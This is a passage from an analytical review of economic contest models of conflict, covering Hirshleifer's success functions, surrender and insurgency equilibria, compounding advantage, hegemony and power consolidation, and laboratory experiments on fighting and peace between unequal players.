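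The weaker side, side 2, keeps its one-in-eight chance of winning only if it has enough resources to spend as much as the prize is worth to it. Suppose it values the prize at 100 but has only 20 units to spend, and the higher effort always wins. Side 1 can then guarantee a win by spending just over 20. In equilibrium it does so four times out of five, while side 2 stays out 95% of the time and wins about one contest in 200. In a contest this decisive, valuing the prize more barely helps a side with so little to spend. If the prize were worth 400 to side 2 and only 100 to side 1, side 2 would still stay out 80% of the time and win about one contest in 200.

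### Surrendering for certain

Outright surrender becomes possible under the alternative formula that Hirshleifer proposed, in which success depends on the *difference* between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

The parameter k plays the role of m. Under this formula, 20 soldiers fare as well against 10 as 1,010 do against 1,000. If k is 0.04 and the opponent spends 50, a side that spends nothing still has a success of about 12%.

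Hirshleifer gave two reasons for preferring this form in military settings. First, its curve is steepest at equal forces, where he thought military experience puts it, since an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. Under the ratio formula, the curve is always steepest below equality. Second, even when nobody resists, a victor must spend resources to find and carry off the spoils, so defeat can leave the loser with something. A nation might therefore sensibly surrender to an aggressor it has no hope of appeasing.

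He worked through an example with stakes of 400 and 100 and k = 0.04. An extra unit of effort by either side adds k·p₁p₂ to that side's success. Since p₁p₂ is never more than a quarter, side 2 can gain at most 0.04 × 100 × 0.25 = 1 from each unit it spends. That is no more than the unit itself, so side 2 spends nothing. Side 1 raises its effort until 0.04 × 400 × p₁p₂ falls to 1, at an effort of 65.8. The shares are then 93.3% and 6.7%, and the average gains are 307.4 and 6.7. Neither side would gain by changing its effort, so this is an equilibrium in which side 2 submits. Side 2 gains more this way than the 4 it gained by fighting under the ratio formula at m = 1.

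If both stakes are worth 4/k or less (100 in this case), neither side gains by starting a fight, and they divide the prize peacefully. When the stakes differ, there is no equilibrium in which both sides make definite positive efforts. An extra unit of effort adds the same amount to either side's success, so it cannot be worth exactly its cost to both. Hirshleifer noted that this conclusion depends on a constant cost per unit of effort. If each further unit costs more than the last, both sides may fight.

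Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under idealised conditions, in which the battlefield is uniform, both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, where information is imperfect, and where the victor becomes tired or distracted. In his account, a weaker side survives defeat because the stronger side can't find or reach everything the weaker side has. Anything that removes hiding places or improves the victor's information would make the ratio form more applicable, and under that form a side that stops resisting loses the whole prize.

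He offered these as expectations and did not test them. The difference formula is also awkward because it makes ten extra soldiers matter as much between large armies as between small ones.

### Surrender with occasional attacks

Hirshleifer left open what happens in his model when the weaker side's stake is too large for surrender but too small for an even fight. Ewerhart (2021) resolved this in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proving that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. Two are peace and submission. In the third, *insurgency*, the stronger side exerts a fixed effort while the weaker side usually does nothing and occasionally attacks with more force than its opponent. In the fourth, which he calls war or mutual raids, both sides randomise their effort. In every case except an even contest, the weaker side has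 a positive probability of making no effort.

Solving his conditions for Hirshleifer's stakes, where the prize is worth 400 to side 1 and 100 to side 2, gives peace up to k = 0.01 and submission from there to about 0.059. At k = 0.065 there is insurgency. Side 1 spends about 56, while side 2 spends nothing 89% of the time and about 78 otherwise, when it wins four times in five. At slightly higher values of k, side 1 starts to randomise as well. A more decisive conflict can thus bring a side that had surrendered back into the fight. This happens because side 2 keeps less by submitting, only 2.5% of the prize at k = 0.065, and because the extra force an attacker needs on top of its opponent's is smaller relative to the prize.

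Ewerhart found that as k grows without limit, the average gains approach V₁ − V₂ for the stronger side and zero for the weaker. The ratio formula gives these same gains for every m of 2 or more, so the choice between the two formulas matters less the more decisive the conflict is. He also observed that the ratio contest has its own version of insurgency, the middle range in which only the weaker side randomises.

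Ewerhart uses historical cases to illustrate how a conflict can change from one form to another. When a side that had submitted gets cheaper firearms, as Native Americans did through the fur trade, fighting costs it less, and submission can turn first into insurgency and then into war. A large advantage for one side can end a war in submission, and his example is the atomic bomb and Japan's surrender. He concludes that advances in weapons start conflicts more often than they settle them.

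The insurgency result also depends on how luck enters the model. When Ewerhart repeated the analysis with Che and Gale's version, which spreads the random element evenly over a fixed range, insurgency appeared only if the weaker side's stake had one exact value. So it would be rash to treat the 89% above as a forecast for any actual guerrilla war. The prediction that a weaker side is sometimes inactive is more robust.

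A difference formula also does not always lead to surrender. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) models rivals who spend money on evidence to convince an audience, as in a lawsuit or an election campaign. Success again depends on a difference, but each side's evidence has diminishing returns. In the simplest version, each side's best effort does not depend on its rival's, and both can stay active in equilibrium. Surrender occurs in Hirshleifer's version because a side's effort has increasing returns until it matches its rival's, so small efforts gain too little to be worthwhile for a side that is far behind.

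### What a side keeps when it quits

In the common-pool model, neither side stops fighting, because a side that did would lose everything it produced. If the poorer side in the four-to-one case could withdraw and keep its 20 units, it would do so once m exceeded 1.4.

The weaker side's prospects therefore depend on whether its opponent will leave it alone if it withdraws. A company that abandons a race for a licence can go on with its other business. A state whose territory is the prize can't withdraw in this way, and neither can any actor whose opponent would pursue it. In such a conflict, even an extremely weak side may fight constantly, while a side that doesn't fight in a fixed-prize contest may simply have decided that the prize wasn't worth fighting for. The weaker side's fighting effort is thus a poor guide to how close it is to elimination.

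### Dropping out when there are three or more contestants

With a third contestant, one side can withdraw with certainty even under the ratio formula at m = 1, because the other two go on fighting each other and their efforts keep it out. In a two-sided contest, the remaining side would reduce its effort.

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the exact rule for m = 1. With three contestants whose stakes, measured in units of effort, are V₁, V₂ and V₃, the one with the smallest stake stays out if its 1/V is at least the sum of the other two. Against rivals with stakes of 400 and 100, a third contestant drops out if its stake is 80 or less, even though 80 is only a fifth below the second contestant's stake. The threshold rises as the number of rivals grows. Against two rivals with stakes of 100, a contestant drops out at a stake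 of 50 or less, but against ten such rivals it drops out at 90 or less.

A strong side can drive out a weaker opponent by having its own subordinates compete for the prize. Díaz-García and colleagues analysed a coordinator who cannot command its two subordinates but can influence how much each of them values the prize. If costs of effort are equal, the coordinator can shut out a lone opponent completely once the prize is worth at least twice as much to the coordinator as to the opponent. The subordinates in effect compete with each other as well as with the opponent, who then faces too much competition for fighting to be worthwhile. The coordinator in the model ignores the cost of its subordinates' efforts, so the tactic might be less worthwhile in practice than the model suggests.

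Above m = 1, a contestant can be eliminated even if it is as strong as the others. Every active contestant needs a share of at least (m − 1)/m, so at most m/(m − 1) contestants can be active, which is three at m = 1.5 and six at m = 1.2. Suppose there are four identical contestants at m = 1.5. Any two can fight while the other two stay out, and any three can fight while the fourth stays out. All ten arrangements are equilibria, because an outsider would lose by joining. Which contestants stay out depends on who was expected to fight, so it can't be predicted by comparing their resources.

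Predicting the outcome can also be computationally hard. When enough contestants have an m between 1 and 2, deciding whether any equilibrium in pure strategies exists is *NP-complete*, as He and colleagues proved, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. If every contestant's m is above 2, no such equilibrium exists, since each active contestant would need more than half the prize.

### Fighting on several fronts

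In many conflicts, the side that wins most of the battles takes the prize. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) studied two sides that have different costs of effort and fight all the battles at once. A pure equilibrium exists for every cost ratio and every prize rule they allow only if decisiveness within each battle is at most 1/k, where k is half the number of battles, rounded up. This limit is 1 for a single battle, 1/2 for three battles and 1/5 for nine. Above the limit, a sufficiently disadvantaged side prefers to withdraw if the prize goes to whoever wins the majority.

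Luck in separate battles tends to average out, so a series of quite random battles can add up to a decisive war. Suppose each unit of effort costs the weaker side twice as much, and m is only 0.5 in each battle. When each side's marginal gain from effort equals its marginal cost, the weaker side wins about 41% of the battles. With nine battles, it has a 30% chance of winning the majority and its effort costs 26% of the value of the prize, so fighting is still worthwhile. With eleven battles, its chance is 27.9% and its cost 28.3%, so it would rather not fight. Splitting the prize in proportion to the number of battles won removes this problem. Fan and colleagues note that a pure equilibrium then exists for any number of battles and any cost ratio, provided m in each battle is no more than 1.

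## When does an advantage compound until one side is gone?

An advantage compounds when what a side wins in one round adds to the force it can field in the next. In the simplest model, the weaker side loses ground every round once decisiveness (m) exceeds 1. This threshold is well below 3, the value at which a richer side can first pull ahead in a single common-pool contest. It depends on how the sides choose their effort and how much each puts at risk, and other assumptions can raise it to 2 or lower it to zero.

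The model comes from Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. His examples of anarchy, or rivalry with no authority above the rivals, include nations competing for the world's resources, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He distinguished anarchy from chaos because such rivalries can settle into a stable order, and he asked what makes that order break down.

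### When winnings pay for the next round

In this model, the sides fight over the resource base itself, such as land, and not over what they produce with it. Each side puts a fraction f of its holdings, its *fighting intensity*, into fighting and produces with the rest. The formulas and figures below are independent calculations from the simplest version of these assumptions, in which both sides are equally good at producing and fighting.

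Side 1's fighting effort is f₁R₁, so the ratio formula gives p₁/p₂ = (f₁R₁ / f₂R₂)^m. The balance between the two sides lasts only if each ends a round with the share it had at the start, which means that R₁/R₂ must equal p₁/p₂. Putting this into the formula and solving gives

p₁ / p₂ = (f₁ / f₂)^(m/(1−m))

The outcome now depends only on the intensities, not on starting resources. The exponent is 1 at m = 0.5, 3 at m = 0.75 and 9 at m = 0.9. If one side fights 10% more intensely than its rival, it ends up with 1.1 times its rival's resources at m = 0.5, but 2.4 times at m = 0.9. So even below the threshold, a small difference in intensity can leave one side with much less than the other.

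To see when the balance is stable, suppose both sides fight with equal intensity. The ratio of their efforts then equals the ratio of their resources, and each round raises the resource ratio to the power m. The table starts from a 60:40 split, a ratio of 1.5.

| Decisiveness (m) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
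| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.84 | 2.49 | 3.93 | 7.79 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 25.6 | 657 |

The gap between the two sides closes, whatever its size, when decisiveness (m) is below 1, and widens at an accelerating rate when m is above 1. After four rounds at m = 2, the weaker side has about 0.15% of the total. Hausken likewise describes Hirshleifer's model as breaking down abruptly when decisiveness is above 1.

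The further m is above 1, the faster the stronger side's advantage grows. From 60:40, the ratio passes 100 to 1 after 26 rounds at m = 1.1, 6 at m = 1.5 and 4 at m = 2. A nearly equal start delays this outcome but does not prevent it. From 51:49, it takes 50, 12 and 7 rounds. The model does not specify how long a round lasts, so a value of m above 1 implies that the advantage will keep growing, but not whether the weaker side will be eliminated in months or centuries.

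Above the threshold, the weaker side can still survive by fighting more intensely than its rival. At m = 2, a side with 40 units against 60 keeps its share if its intensity is 22% higher than its rival's, and increases its share if the difference is larger. This works only if the stronger side doesn't respond.

### When the sides become too poor to go on

Hirshleifer's second condition concerns income. If the sides care about the income they will have once the balance has settled, side 1 chooses f₁ to maximise R·p₁(1 − f₁). Write M for the exponent m/(1 − m). A small increase in f₁ raises side 1's share by M·p₁p₂/f₁, and the fraction 1 − f₁ of that gain goes into production. The same increase takes p₁ out of production. Gain and loss balance when f₁ = M·p₂(1 − f₁). For two equal sides p₂ is one half, and the solution is

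f = m / (2 − m)

Each side therefore puts a third of its resources into fighting at m = 0.5, 60% at m = 0.75 and 82% at m = 0.9. At m = 1 nothing would remain for production.

Each side's income is R(1 − m)/(2 − m), and it must be at least the viability minimum y. Rearranging gives

m ≤ (R − 2y) / (R − y)

With R = 100 and y = 20, the limit is 0.75. At that limit, each side holds 50 units, spends 30 on fighting and lives on the remaining 20. The limit is below 1 for any positive y, so as conflict becomes more decisive, two equal, far-sighted rivals always become too poor to sustain the balance before an advantage starts to compound.

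More rivals make this worse. Each of N equal sides has an income of R(1 − m)/(N − m). In peace, 100 units of resources would support five sides that need 20 each. Under conflict, the same resources support four sides at m = 0.25, three at m = 0.5 and two at m = 0.75.

According to *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, anarchy may give way to a more organised system, such as hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer called *amorphy*, meaning an absence of form. Hierarchy naturally results when one side grows until nobody can oppose it. In amorphy, rivals still compete, but they consume resources on the move and don't try to hold them. Hirshleifer's example was fish in the open sea, where food moves around too much for a territory to be worth defending. Amorphy therefore ends the fighting, and the weaker side may well survive. Low incomes could plausibly lead to it, if rivals have too little to defend anything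 and stop trying.

### When each side adjusts its effort

The threshold of 1 depends on the assumption that both sides fight with the same intensity, however far ahead the stronger one is. The paradox of power gives a reason to doubt this, because a side that already holds most of the resources has less to gain from fighting.

Suppose two sides care only about the current round, and each brings its resources into the contest and then produces with whatever it holds afterwards. The balancing condition gives f₁ = m·p₂/(1 + m·p₂), so the larger side fights with a smaller fraction of its resources. As a result, an equal balance recovers from small disturbances up to m = 2. At m = 1.5, a ratio of 1.5 falls to 1.39 after one round and 1.30 after two. With equal intensities, it would rise to 1.84 and then 2.49.

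Above m = 2 the gap widens up to a limit, which is about 52 to 1 at m = 3. At that point the weaker side puts three quarters of its resources into fighting, and the stronger side only about 5%. The two sides began with 100 units between them, and the weaker side is left with an income of about 0.5. If it can live on that income, it survives because its rival doesn't find it worthwhile to eliminate it.

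A side that looked ahead would have more reason to eliminate its rival. If both sides weigh the next round as heavily as the current one, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.46. At that threshold, equal sides put 70% of their resources into fighting, compared with 42% if they consider only the current round. Longer horizons would probably lower the threshold further. In Hirshleifer's settled balance, where only the long run counts, coexistence ends at a decisiveness of 1 or less.

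In most other models, looking ahead also makes conflict worse. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari's *A Theory of Power Wars* studies wars that shift power without eliminating the loser, and finds that players who consider the future distribution of power are usually more aggressive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that longer time horizons can lead to open conflict where short ones would have led to a settlement. Contrary to the common intuition, patience can make peace less likely, because a victory that brings benefits in every later round is worth more to someone who cares about those rounds.

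### How much each side has at risk

Hirshleifer's formula redivides the whole resource base in every round. Real rivals usually risk only part of what they have, and the threshold depends on how the amount at risk grows with a side's size.

If one of two nearly equal sides is 1% larger and therefore makes 1% more effort, the ratio formula gives it about m% more of the stakes than its rival. If it also contributed e% more to the stakes than its rival, it gains when m is greater than e and loses when m is smaller. In Hirshleifer's case everything is at risk, so the larger side risks 1% more and e is 1.

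A refuge raises the threshold. If 10 of each side's 50 units are beyond the enemy's reach, 40 remain exposed, and a side that grows by 1% exposes 1.25% more. The balance is then stable up to m = 1.25. If half of each side's resources were out of reach, it would be stable up to m = 2. A refuge also limits the damage once the balance fails. With 10 units protected on each side and m = 2, a 60:40 split ends near 89:11, and no increase in m can push the weaker side below 10. Its survival therefore depends on whether the refuge yields more than the viability minimum.

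In a border war, by contrast, two neighbours share one frontier, so a large country and a small one may each have about the same amount of land within the other's reach. Then e is zero, and any positive level of decisiveness favours the larger side in every round. Starting from 60:40, with 5 units from each side at stake per round and m = 0.5, the larger side gains only half a unit in the first round. The gains grow, and the smaller side disappears after roughly 30 rounds. In Hirshleifer's version, the same m would bring the two sides almost level within four rounds.

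An advantage can still compound if the fighting destroys everything the winner captures, because the loser shrinks even though the winner gains nothing. At m = 2, a 60:40 split would become 64 to 1 after four rounds if every captured unit were destroyed, compared with 657 to 1 if none were. The same holds if the conqueror can't use captured resources, for example because the inhabitants refuse to work or fight for it.

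Conquest reduces the ratio of the winner's strength to the loser's only if holding each captured unit ties down more of the winner's units than that ratio. A side twice as large as its rival, for example, would have to lose the use of more than two units for each one it captured. A larger lead is therefore harder for the burden of occupation to reverse.

### When strength fades with distance

Kenneth Boulding, from whom Hirshleifer took the idea of viability, argued in the early 1960s that a side's strength declines with distance from its home base. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Two sides sit at opposite ends of a line, and each one's resources equal the length of line it holds. A side's strength falls by a constant percentage with each step away from home. The stronger side at each point wins it, so each local fight is perfectly decisive.

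The border between the two sides is stable if strength falls by at least 63% between a side's home and the midpoint. If it falls by 78%, a side with 40% of the line recovers, but a side with less than about 7% does not. If it falls by only 39%, the side with 40% is gone after three rounds. Distance can therefore preserve a balance that the outcome of any single battle would seem to rule out. Anything that reduces the loss of strength over distance weakens this protection, even if weapons are no more decisive than before.

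### Outsiders and hegemony

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) model societies that win or lose units of land with chances that depend on their relative power. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards *hegemony*, in which one state controls its whole region for long periods, interrupted by shorter periods of conflict between rival states. The societies with the most powerful states prevail, and in the model these societies are overtaxed and worse for their inhabitants.

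Levine and Modica count how long hegemonic states ruled several regions:

| Region and period | Share of the time under a hegemon |
|---|---|
| China, 2,234 years from 221 BCE | 72% |
| Egypt, 2686 to 1069 BCE | 87% |
| Persia, 550 BCE to 651 CE | 84% |

India and continental Europe after the fall of Rome are the exceptions. Levine and Modica attribute both to interference by outsiders protected by geography. Scandinavians raided Europe from across the water, and England later intervened repeatedly on the Continent, always on the weaker side. Central Asians repeatedly invaded India, but no Indian power conquered Central Asia. The outsiders' populations were only about 5% to 8% as large as those of the regions they disturbed. In the model, greater outside influence reduces the fraction of time that a hegemon rules.

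A small protected party can thus keep one side from taking over a much larger system. This explanation fits the cases, but it was proposed after the fact and the cases are few. The regions' boundaries are also a problem, since "China" is partly defined by what Chinese empires managed to hold. Levine and Modica discount the Mongols because Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population, but the Mongols conquered China, so population is a poor measure of an outsider's influence. Hegemony in these records was also often reversible, with five breaks in China's over 2,234 years. A state that loses its independence can re-emerge because its people and land are still there, whereas extinction in the models is permanent.

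In *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024) model a group's chance of starting a conflict as a function of its power. The form of that function determines whether the model's long-run outcome is hegemony or a balance of power. They note that most work has looked only at how power affects success once a conflict is under way.

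### Fights to the finish

So far, p₁ has been a share of the resources. If it is instead the chance of winning all of them, either side can be eliminated even when decisiveness is low. *Dynamic Winner-take-all Conflict* compares the two readings in repeated conflict and finds that the winner-take-all version adds extinctions, frequent changes in dominance, and something like the rise and fall of great powers.

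Two sides have 50 units each, and in every round one side takes 10 from the other. If a coin toss decides each round, so that m is 0, one side has lost everything after 25 rounds on average. At m = 1, this takes about nine rounds. Decisiveness affects how long the contest lasts and how much a lead is worth, but luck alone eventually eliminates one side unless there is a refuge, an agreement to stop, or stakes that shrink as a side becomes weaker.

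*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models a ruling group, such as a military junta, whose members share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any member can start a fight, and the losers are permanently excluded. With two members, sharing is stable only if decisiveness, m, is exactly 1. The stronger member prefers to fight when m is above 1, and the weaker one does when m is below 1. For example, if their power is 60 and 40, the stronger has a 69% chance of winning everything at m = 2, compared with a 60% share without fighting. At m = 0.5, the weaker has a 45% chance, compared with a 40% share.

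The result depends partly on the model's assumption that fighting uses up nothing. At m = 2, a war that destroyed more than 13% of the prize would leave the stronger member better off sharing. At m = 0.5, a loss of about 11% would do the same for the weaker member. Destructive wars may therefore make sharing stable over a range around m = 1, which widens as the damage grows. Polborn and Polborn also rule out side-payments, which a member could use to buy off an attacker.

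With three members, a very decisive conflict can discourage some attacks. Let their power be 20, 35 and 45, and let m be 3. If the two weaker members attacked the strongest together, they would have a 65% chance of removing it. The weakest would then have a 16% chance of beating its former ally, so its overall chance of being the last one left would be about 10%, half its share in peace. It therefore refuses to join. But the strongest member can attack the middle one alone. The weakest does best to stay out of that fight, and the strongest has a 63% chance of being the last one left, compared with its 45% share in peace. Polborn and Polborn find that sharing among three is stable only if their power differs substantially and the outcome of a fight is neither too random nor too predictable. They compare such struggles to the Second Roman Triumvirate, in which Octavian removed Lepidus while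 Mark Antony stood by, and then defeated Antony.

### When power wears out

A weaker side can also disappear from a contest without losing any resources to its rival, if maintaining its strength stops being worthwhile. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) treats power as an asset that depreciates unless its owner invests in it, and each further increase requires more investment. In every period, the contestants compete for a new prize, and their chances of winning depend on the differences in their power, as in Hirshleifer's difference formula. The outcomes that can last are equal power for everyone, power held by a few, and power held by one.

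Under the difference formula, one more unit of power is worth k·p(1 − p) to a contestant whose chance of winning is p, where k is the decisiveness parameter. If one contestant has an 80% chance and four others have 5% each, the unit is worth 0.16k to the strongest and about 0.05k to each of the others. If the upkeep of a unit falls between these two values, the strongest maintains its power while the others let theirs run down. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*.

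Equality fails in large groups for the same reason. Among N equal contestants, a unit of power is worth k(N − 1)/N² to each of them, which is 0.25k for two, 0.09k for ten and 0.01k for a hundred. At some group size, this value falls below the unit's upkeep. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) concludes that only strong dictatorships and concentrated oligarchies remain stable in sufficiently large societies.

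Two contestants are a special case because p(1 − p) is the same for both, so they have the same reason to invest however far apart they are. The gap widens only if the stronger side can also gain power using fewer resources. Adding weak contestants can therefore speed up the concentration of power. Levine and Modica's outsiders slow it down because they have a protected base, while Papazyan's contestants must spend resources to keep whatever power they have.

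Papazyan's players live for one period and pass their power on to successors. He reports that moderately forward-looking players behave similarly, but that the results change when players are very patient. Under the difference formula, a discouraged contestant keeps a small chance of winning. It stops competing for power but, unlike the loser in a fight to the finish, it can return if the cost of building strength falls.

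## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

In laboratory experiments, people usually respond to changes in the rules of conflict in the direction that contest models predict, but often not by the predicted amount. They produce less when fighting is more profitable, they spend less on fighting when the two sides are very unequal, and a poorer player can gain on a richer one. However, they tend to spend more than predicted on contests for fixed prizes, and to fight somewhat less than predicted when they share an output with the same partner for many rounds. Because the researchers choose the contest success function in all these experiments, the results show how people respond to a given decisiveness (m), but not how decisive real conflicts are.

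### Poorer players against richer ones

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 participants that tested Hirshleifer's common-pool model. Participants played in pairs, and each divided an endowment between production and fighting. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners from round to round.

The results supported the paradox of power. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) summarises two of them. Participants produced less when the rules favoured taking rather than producing, and under certain rules of fighting, the gap between the two players' incomes was smaller than the gap between their endowments. Because the gap narrowed only under certain rules, the second result fits Hirshleifer's claim that the richer side gains once decisiveness is high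 enough, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular threshold. In the additive model, the threshold ranges from m = 3 to above 6 depending on the resource ratio, so an experiment would need many values of m and several ratios to trace it.

Durham and colleagues also compared the Nash equilibrium with a cooperative solution, in which the pair maximises its joint income. Players' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium but deviated somewhat towards cooperation. The deviation was larger among fixed partners, and larger in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Players who fought less than predicted tended to have partners who did the same. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate, since repeated play with one partner gives both time to understand each other.

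In the model, a side gains little in any one round by breaking a truce, which may be why cooperation can take hold. In the earlier example with 70 and 30 units at m = 1, both sides put 25 into fighting and end with 25. If both cut their effort to 20, each ends with 30. The richer side could then gain only about 0.6 units by going back to nearly 25, while the other side would lose more than 5. With so little to gain, even a small chance of retaliation in later rounds makes breaking the truce a bad idea.

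Simple mistakes could produce some of the same departure from the prediction. A poorer player whose best choice is to put everything into fighting can err only by fighting too little. But independent mistakes would not be correlated between partners, so the correlation that Durham and colleagues found favours their explanation.

### Unequal strength and a fixed prize

Fixed-prize experiments usually find the opposite deviation, with people fighting harder than predicted. In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), 180 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency, worth four US dollars in total. Decisiveness was 1 throughout. Each franc bid by the stronger player counted for four times as much as a franc bid by the weaker one, or one and a half times as much in the more balanced version. Pairs stayed together for 15 rounds, then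 everyone switched roles and partners for 15 more.

The model predicts that both players spend the same amount, because the prize is worth the same to both. The table compares the predictions with the averages in the sessions where players had to compete.

| Player | Predicted spending | Observed spending | Predicted average gain | Observed average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, at 4 to 1 | 16 | 21.4 | 64 | 55.2 |
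| Weaker, at 4 to 1 | 16 | 23.7 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Stronger, at 1.5 to 1 | 24 | 27.9 | 36 | 33.1 |
| Weaker, at 1.5 to 1 | 24 | 27.2 | 16 | 11.8 |

The model predicted that players would spend 8 francs less in the unbalanced contest than in the balanced one, and the estimated difference was 7.8 francs. Kimbrough and colleagues also found no significant difference between the spending of stronger and weaker players. But players spent more than predicted in both contests, by about 15% in the balanced one and 41% in the unbalanced one.

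Overspending hurt the weaker player at four to one most. It had only 4 francs to gain on average, and the overspending wiped that out, so it would have done as well by never bidding. In equilibrium, a weaker side always fights at m = 1, but only because its rival holds back, and a rival who overspends enough can make giving up the better choice. If the stronger player bid 25 francs or more every round, the weaker player's best reply would be to bid nothing. Against a stronger player who bid 21.4 francs every round, the best reply would have been about 7 francs, for an average gain of about half a franc. The weaker players bid more than three times that best reply on average.

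People in contest experiments often spend more than the models predict. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Sheremeta, a co-author, which found significantly more spending than predicted in 28 of 30 experiments. They list several possible causes, including pleasure in winning, spite towards the opponent, mistakes and the way an experiment structures its payments, and say that researchers do not agree on which matters most. The cause would affect how far the finding applies to AI systems. Any decision-maker could make mistakes, but there is less reason to expect an AI system to enjoy winning for its own sake.

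Whether people overspend also depends on which prediction one compares them with, and it is easy to use the wrong one at high decisiveness. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published an early experimental test of Tullock's contest in 1989, five years before Baye, Kovenock and de Vries solved the case of m above 2. Until then, the obvious benchmark was the balancing condition. At m = 3 and a prize of 100, it predicts that two equal players will each spend 75, but in the true equilibrium each spends no more than 50 on average. If players spent 60 on average, an experimenter using the old benchmark would conclude that they underspend, when they actually overspend.

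These experiments don't test how often the weaker side drops out when m is above 1. They do suggest that real people would drop out less readily than the formulas imply, since players in the unequal contest kept bidding for no gain. Animals may be more cautious. Kimbrough and colleagues cite research on many species showing that contests over resources are shorter when the contestants are more unequal. One explanation is that animals assess their opponent's strength and stop when they seem likely to lose, since a misjudgment can injure or kill them, while the players risked only a few francs.

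### Producers and predators

In the experiments described so far, everyone could both produce and fight. Duffy and Kim instead had groups of ten students play 30 rounds, and in each round every student chose to be either a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between production and defence, and predators spent all of theirs taking what producers made. The split of the output followed a version of the ratio formula at m = 1, with a built-in advantage of 3.4 for predators. In equilibrium, seven of the ten are predators, and the other three spend 70% of their time on defence.

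Two of the three groups came close to this. Their producers spent an average of about 69% of their time on defence in the last ten rounds. The third group's producers spent only 29%. Weak defence made predation more attractive, so about eight of the ten students chose it in a typical round. In two rounds all ten did, and everyone earned nothing because nobody produced. The same happened once in another group, in the first round. Duffy and Kim compare these rounds to Hirshleifer's amorphy. But all-predator play was not an equilibrium, since any one student would have earned more by producing, and it never lasted more than one round at a time.

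Three further groups had an eleventh member who set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as a producer. Once that member required 80% defence, predation was no longer profitable. In the last ten rounds, the required level averaged 79%, and fewer than one student in ten was a predator. In equilibrium, everyone then earns $1.20 a round, whereas without the eleventh member predators earn 60 cents and producers 41 cents. All three eleventh members later lowered defence to 70%, hoping that the others would keep producing, but had little success.

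Predators were equally strong in both versions, so the improvement came from coordination. A producer acting alone has little effect on the whole group's protection. But in the experiment, the ruler's decision was binding, enforcing it cost nothing, and the ruler's pay rose and fell with that of the producers. A ruler who could keep part of the output might have behaved very differently.

Duffy and Kim also describe an experiment by John Carter and Charles Anderton (2001) in which a defender moved first and an attacker responded after seeing the defence. As predicted, predation increased when it became more effective.

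### Winnings that carry over

All of these experiments give players a fresh endowment in each round. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) describes a contest for power among six players in which winnings could help a player win again. The prizes were chickens, and in one version players could use them as patronage to buy the support of others. In that version, the top player won almost half of the chickens on average, and the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, the top player won 20% and the bottom player 13%, compared with equal shares of about 17%. Winning a chicken without patronage also made a player less likely to win later ones.

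This is laboratory evidence for compounding, which appeared when the only change to the game was to let players turn winnings into strength. The inequality was less extreme than the model predicted, so people may concentrate power more slowly than the equations predict. But six students in a short game are weak evidence of how much more slowly.

### Whether unequal sides make peace

A weaker side can also survive by avoiding a fight. In half of their sessions, Kimbrough and colleagues let the players settle by a fair coin toss if both agreed. The toss gives each side an average of 50 francs. The weaker player should always accept the toss, but a player more than about 2.4 times as strong as its opponent should refuse, because it expects more than 50 francs from fighting. Every pair should therefore fight when the stronger player is 4 times as strong, and no pair should fight when it is 1.5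 times as strong.

Pairs fought 63% of the time at four to one and 40% of the time at 1.5 to one. Weaker players refused the coin in only 6% of rounds at four to one and 13% at 1.5 to one, while stronger players refused it in 60% and 33%. At four to one, stronger players refused more often with experience, which moved them towards the prediction. Kimbrough and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between prediction and behaviour. When the prediction is exactly 0% or 100%, any mistake moves behaviour towards the middle. The stronger player also had only 14 francs to gain from choosing correctly in either version.

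The peace that occurred at four to one offers a weaker side little reassurance. It depended on stronger players passing up a profit, which they did less often over time, and on the experimenters enforcing the result of the coin toss. Outside the laboratory, a stronger side that loses the toss can still attack.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that unequal strength made conflict more likely when the players made their own demands, but not when they were responding to a mediator's proposal. The players' demands reflected their strengths, but each had to guess what the other would ask for, and outcomes were most efficient when power was balanced.

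Repetition and destruction also affect how much people fight. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict*, found that people put less into fighting when they met the same opponent repeatedly, and that some pairs reached peace. They also found that fighting can fall even in single encounters if the defeated player can destroy resources, probably because the victor then has less to win. A weaker side may therefore be safer if it can credibly threaten to destroy what it is about to lose. In *The Costs of Conflict*, participants chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate. They cooperated nearly a third more often when heavier arms made conflict more destructive than when the destruction didn't depend on their spending.

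The richer side might also buy peace by giving the other side part of its wealth. *Peace in an unequal world*, a registered design for a winner-take-all contest, tests this with players who start with 80 and 120 tokens. They can transfer tokens to each other in only one of the two conditions.

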